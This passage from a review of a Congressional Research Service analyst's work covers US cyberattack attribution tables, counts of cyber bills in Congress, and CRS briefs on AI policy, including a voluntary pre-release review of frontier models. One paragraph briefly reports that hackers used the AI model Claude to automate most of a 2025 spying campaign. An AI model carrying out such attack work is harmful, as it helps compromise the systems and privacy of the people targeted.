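The state table lists attacks that the government has attributed to people working on behalf of a country. The criminal table lists attacks by people based abroad who, the government has determined, acted for personal gain. It gives the attackers' country of residence, which does not imply that the country's government was involved.

The 2015 theft of data from Anthem, a health insurer, shows how hard this distinction can be to make. The state table lists China as the country and "Fujie Wang, and others" as the perpetrators. It cites the May 2019 announcement of their indictment, in which the Justice Department described Wang as a member of a China-based hacking group and said the breach affected over 78 million people. An indictment ranks high as evidence of who carried out an attack, but this one did not accuse the hackers of working for the Chinese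 state.

Jaikaran explains in a note to the table that he included the entry anyway because officials have "since speculated" that the Chinese government directed the attack. He cites a July 2020 speech by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. The link to the state therefore depends on the weakest kind of primary source. The table's entry on Equifax, the subject of Jaikaran's 2017 testimony, has firmer support because the Justice Department charged members of China's military with that theft.

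Some rows in the criminal table don't fit the stated rules. One concerns a North Korean bank representative who laundered cryptocurrency "to generate revenue for North Korea", which is hard to describe as personal gain. According to the text, the table leaves out attackers from the United States because they may face state as well as federal charges and the search does not cover state cases. Yet two rows list the United States as the only country of residence, one for a man in Alabama who hacked the Securities and Exchange Commission's account on X and one for a man in Illinois who sold tools for knocking websites offline. These slips affect few rows, but the entries are worth checking before using the table for statistics.

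### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The edition of 9 August 2023, in which Jaikaran covered attacks from 2012 to 2022, had 30 state campaigns and 30 criminal attacks. The method was the same. By May 2026 the state table had grown by more than half:

| Country | State campaigns, August 2023 | State campaigns, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 16 |
| Russia | 8 | 14 |
| Iran | 10 | 11 |
| North Korea | 3 | 6 |
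| Total | 30 | 47 |

Iran had the most entries in 2023, and China has the most now. The entries added for China include the Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, hackers got into critical infrastructure so they could disrupt it later if ordered to. In Flax Typhoon, they took over internet-connected cameras and storage devices to use in other attacks. In Salt Typhoon, they broke into telecommunications companies and stole customers' communications.

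One of the North Korean additions is a cyberattack only in a broad sense. North Korean workers deceived American technology companies into hiring them for remote jobs, and their pay helped to fund state programmes. The companies gave them access, so patching a server would not have kept them out.

The larger total includes older attacks, so it does not mean that attacks increased by half. Four of the 17 added campaigns had ended by 2022, and the Justice Department had announced three of those before the 2023 edition came out. One was a Russian operation against energy companies in 135 countries, and the other two were thefts of trade secrets for China. CRS evidently missed these three or left them out of the 2023 edition. The criminal table also gained at least five attacks that had ended by 2021.

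The rows also cover very different amounts of activity. The row for Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, covers attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure, the NotPetya malware, interference in French elections and an attempt to undermine the Winter Olympics. Other rows describe a single theft from one company. Counting rows shows which countries the US government names most often, but not how much harm each has done.

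### Cyber bills in six Congresses

R46974 lists what attackers have done. In the two-page *Legislating on Cybersecurity* (IF12851), dated 17 December 2024, Jaikaran turned to what Congress had done in response. He identified five areas that lawmakers may consider:

- educating, recruiting and retaining skilled workers
- giving agencies legal authority and resources
- deterring threats and responding to them
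- securing international supply chains
- understanding how resilient companies and whole sectors are

The brief also notes that not every incident has an attacker. In 2024 a computer glitch disrupted transport and commerce on a large scale.

Jaikaran briefly summarised the cybersecurity legislation of each Congress since 2013. The early Congresses mostly gave agencies powers and duties, and in 2018 Congress created CISA from an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security. The next Congress set up a Senate-confirmed post in the White House to coordinate the agencies. The 117th Congress provided $4 billion in new funding and passed the law on incident reporting. The 118th added to and clarified the roles of the Departments of Defense and State.

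He measured activity by searching Congress.gov for bills and joint resolutions that matched "cyber". The last column below shows the share that became law, calculated from his figures.

| Congress | Bills | Considered | Passed a chamber | Became law | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113th (2013–2014) | 43 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 19% |
| 114th (2015–2016) | 70 | 34 | 29 | 6 | 9% |
| 115th (2017–2018) | 113 | 46 | 37 | 13 | 12% |
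| 116th (2019–2020) | 75 | 23 | 15 | 4 | 5% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 110 | 41 | 30 | 14 | 13% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 54 | 26 | 6 | 3 | 6% |
| Total | 465 | 190 | 136 | 48 | 10% |

About one in ten of the 465 bills became law, and 275 never got any consideration. Jaikaran wrote that approximately half got committee consideration, but the overall figure is a little lower, at 41%. Bills had a much better chance once a committee took them up. The number that passed a chamber equals 72% of the number considered, although only about a third of those that passed became law.

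Bills in the 118th Congress were about as likely to get consideration as those in the 113th, but only six passed either chamber, compared with 19 in the 113th. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the count stopped on 9 December 2024 and the 118th ran until early January.

A keyword search gives only a rough count of cybersecurity laws. The 2018 report that Jaikaran coordinated listed five new cybersecurity laws for the 113th Congress and one for the 114th, while this table shows eight and six. The search probably picked up laws that mention "cyber" but mainly concern something else. It may also miss proposals that became law, since Congress often puts the text of one bill into another, as it did when it included the incident-reporting bills of 2021 in a spending act. The one-in-ten figure is therefore a rough rate for bills that mention the subject, and the share of cybersecurity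 proposals that become law could be higher or lower.

A second table counts bills by committee. Nearly every committee in Congress received at least one. The House Homeland Security Committee received the most, 86, and sent 28 of them to the full House. Its Senate counterpart received 70 and sent 45 to the full Senate. The House often refers one bill to several committees, so adding up the House figures would count some bills more than once.

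Jaikaran grouped Congress's options by whom they would affect. For federal agencies, Congress can adjust budgets, hold hearings, require strategies or create programmes. For companies, it can set conditions on the use of technology, make rules on data privacy, or require an industry to adopt standards. It can also use incentives, such as grants or protection from lawsuits.

### Where AI enters the work

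Neither *Legislating on Cybersecurity* nor the May 2026 edition of the attack catalogue mentions AI. The catalogue's rules for including attacks may partly explain why it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), by Jaikaran's colleagues Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler, describes a September 2025 spying campaign in which hackers reportedly used the AI model Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work. Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The catalogue's rules treat a company's attribution as only a secondary source, so the campaign could not qualify on Anthropic's attribution alone.

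Jaikaran mentioned AI in passing in his 2021 report on federal networks. His first known publication on AI itself is *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), whose first listed author is Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy. It summarises an order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which covered much more than cybersecurity. The order directed more than 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions. Agencies were to adopt AI with safeguards and hire and train people to work with it, and the United States was to promote common technical standards abroad. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

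### AI in the 2026 cyber strategy

Jaikaran is the sole author of *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy*, a Congressional Research Service Insight dated 11 March 2026, five days after the White House published the strategy. He found that each of the strategy's six parts resembled earlier government policy. For instance, the part on influencing adversaries was similar to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's approach to deterrence.

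This Insight mentions AI several times, always as part of a wider subject. The Administration wanted to speed up the adoption of AI-enabled security tools on federal networks, along with encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It also wanted the country to stay ahead in AI and other technologies, and it wanted to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. In the section on the workforce, Jaikaran suggested that Congress could look at the role of AI and automation, as well as immigration and careers that move between government and business. He did not discuss attackers' use of AI.

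In the Congressional Research Service Insight, Jaikaran noted that the Administration wanted to advance AI and zero-trust security on federal networks but had rescinded some of the Biden Administration's efforts towards the same goals. He left open whether the new work would build on the old or replace it. The White House had promised an action plan but did not appear to have released one with the strategy, so there was little detail to judge.

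Jaikaran gave more space to "hack-back", the idea that private companies should be allowed to attack their attackers' networks. Under the previous strategy, companies were to cooperate with the government against malicious actors, while the new one suggested that companies would act against them directly and independently. He listed questions that had held up the debate in Congress for years, including who would vet the companies, approve their targets and decide which methods they could use. Other questions were what legal protection the companies would have, what part insurers would play, and what risks the companies and the country would run.

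### A brief on advanced AI models

AI became the main subject in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an In Focus dated 9 July about Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency's list of its AI publications, credits the paper to Jaikaran, as first author, and others.

The brief covers the use of AI in cyberattacks, its use in defending against them, and the protection of AI systems themselves. The order directs the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting cybercrimes that involve AI. It also directs agencies to expand their use of AI-enabled defensive tools and to offer cyber tools and services to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure. A new Treasury-led clearinghouse is to collect information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The brief also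 describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

The order centres on a voluntary review of the most advanced AI models. Agencies are to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The aim is to find dangerous abilities before the public can use them. The authors compared this approach to the treatment of sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses.

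They saw several ways the review could fall short. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too little time to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models and threats would also be a new target for hackers. A company that took part could work more closely with security agencies but could also face more probing questions about how it built and trained its model.

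The order set nine tasks, five of them due by 2 July. The Congressional Research Service brief was published a week later but does not report whether agencies had finished those five. It also raises the question of funding, because the order relied on existing funds and the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse.

Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. The authors also noted that the Administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. They suggested that Congress might consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order.

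By 20 November 2026, CRS had also published *Removing PRC Artificial Intelligence Models from Federal Agencies* (IF13336), about models from the People's Republic of China. CRS lists Jaikaran as its only author. It probably came out after the July brief, because its number is higher.

These are the only two of the list's roughly 75 entries that name Jaikaran. He may have written more on AI, since some entries replace co-authors' names with "et al." and the list leaves out products that discuss AI only briefly, such as the Insight on the cyber strategy. Even so, AI is a small and recent part of his known work, and he has mostly approached it through the security of government systems.
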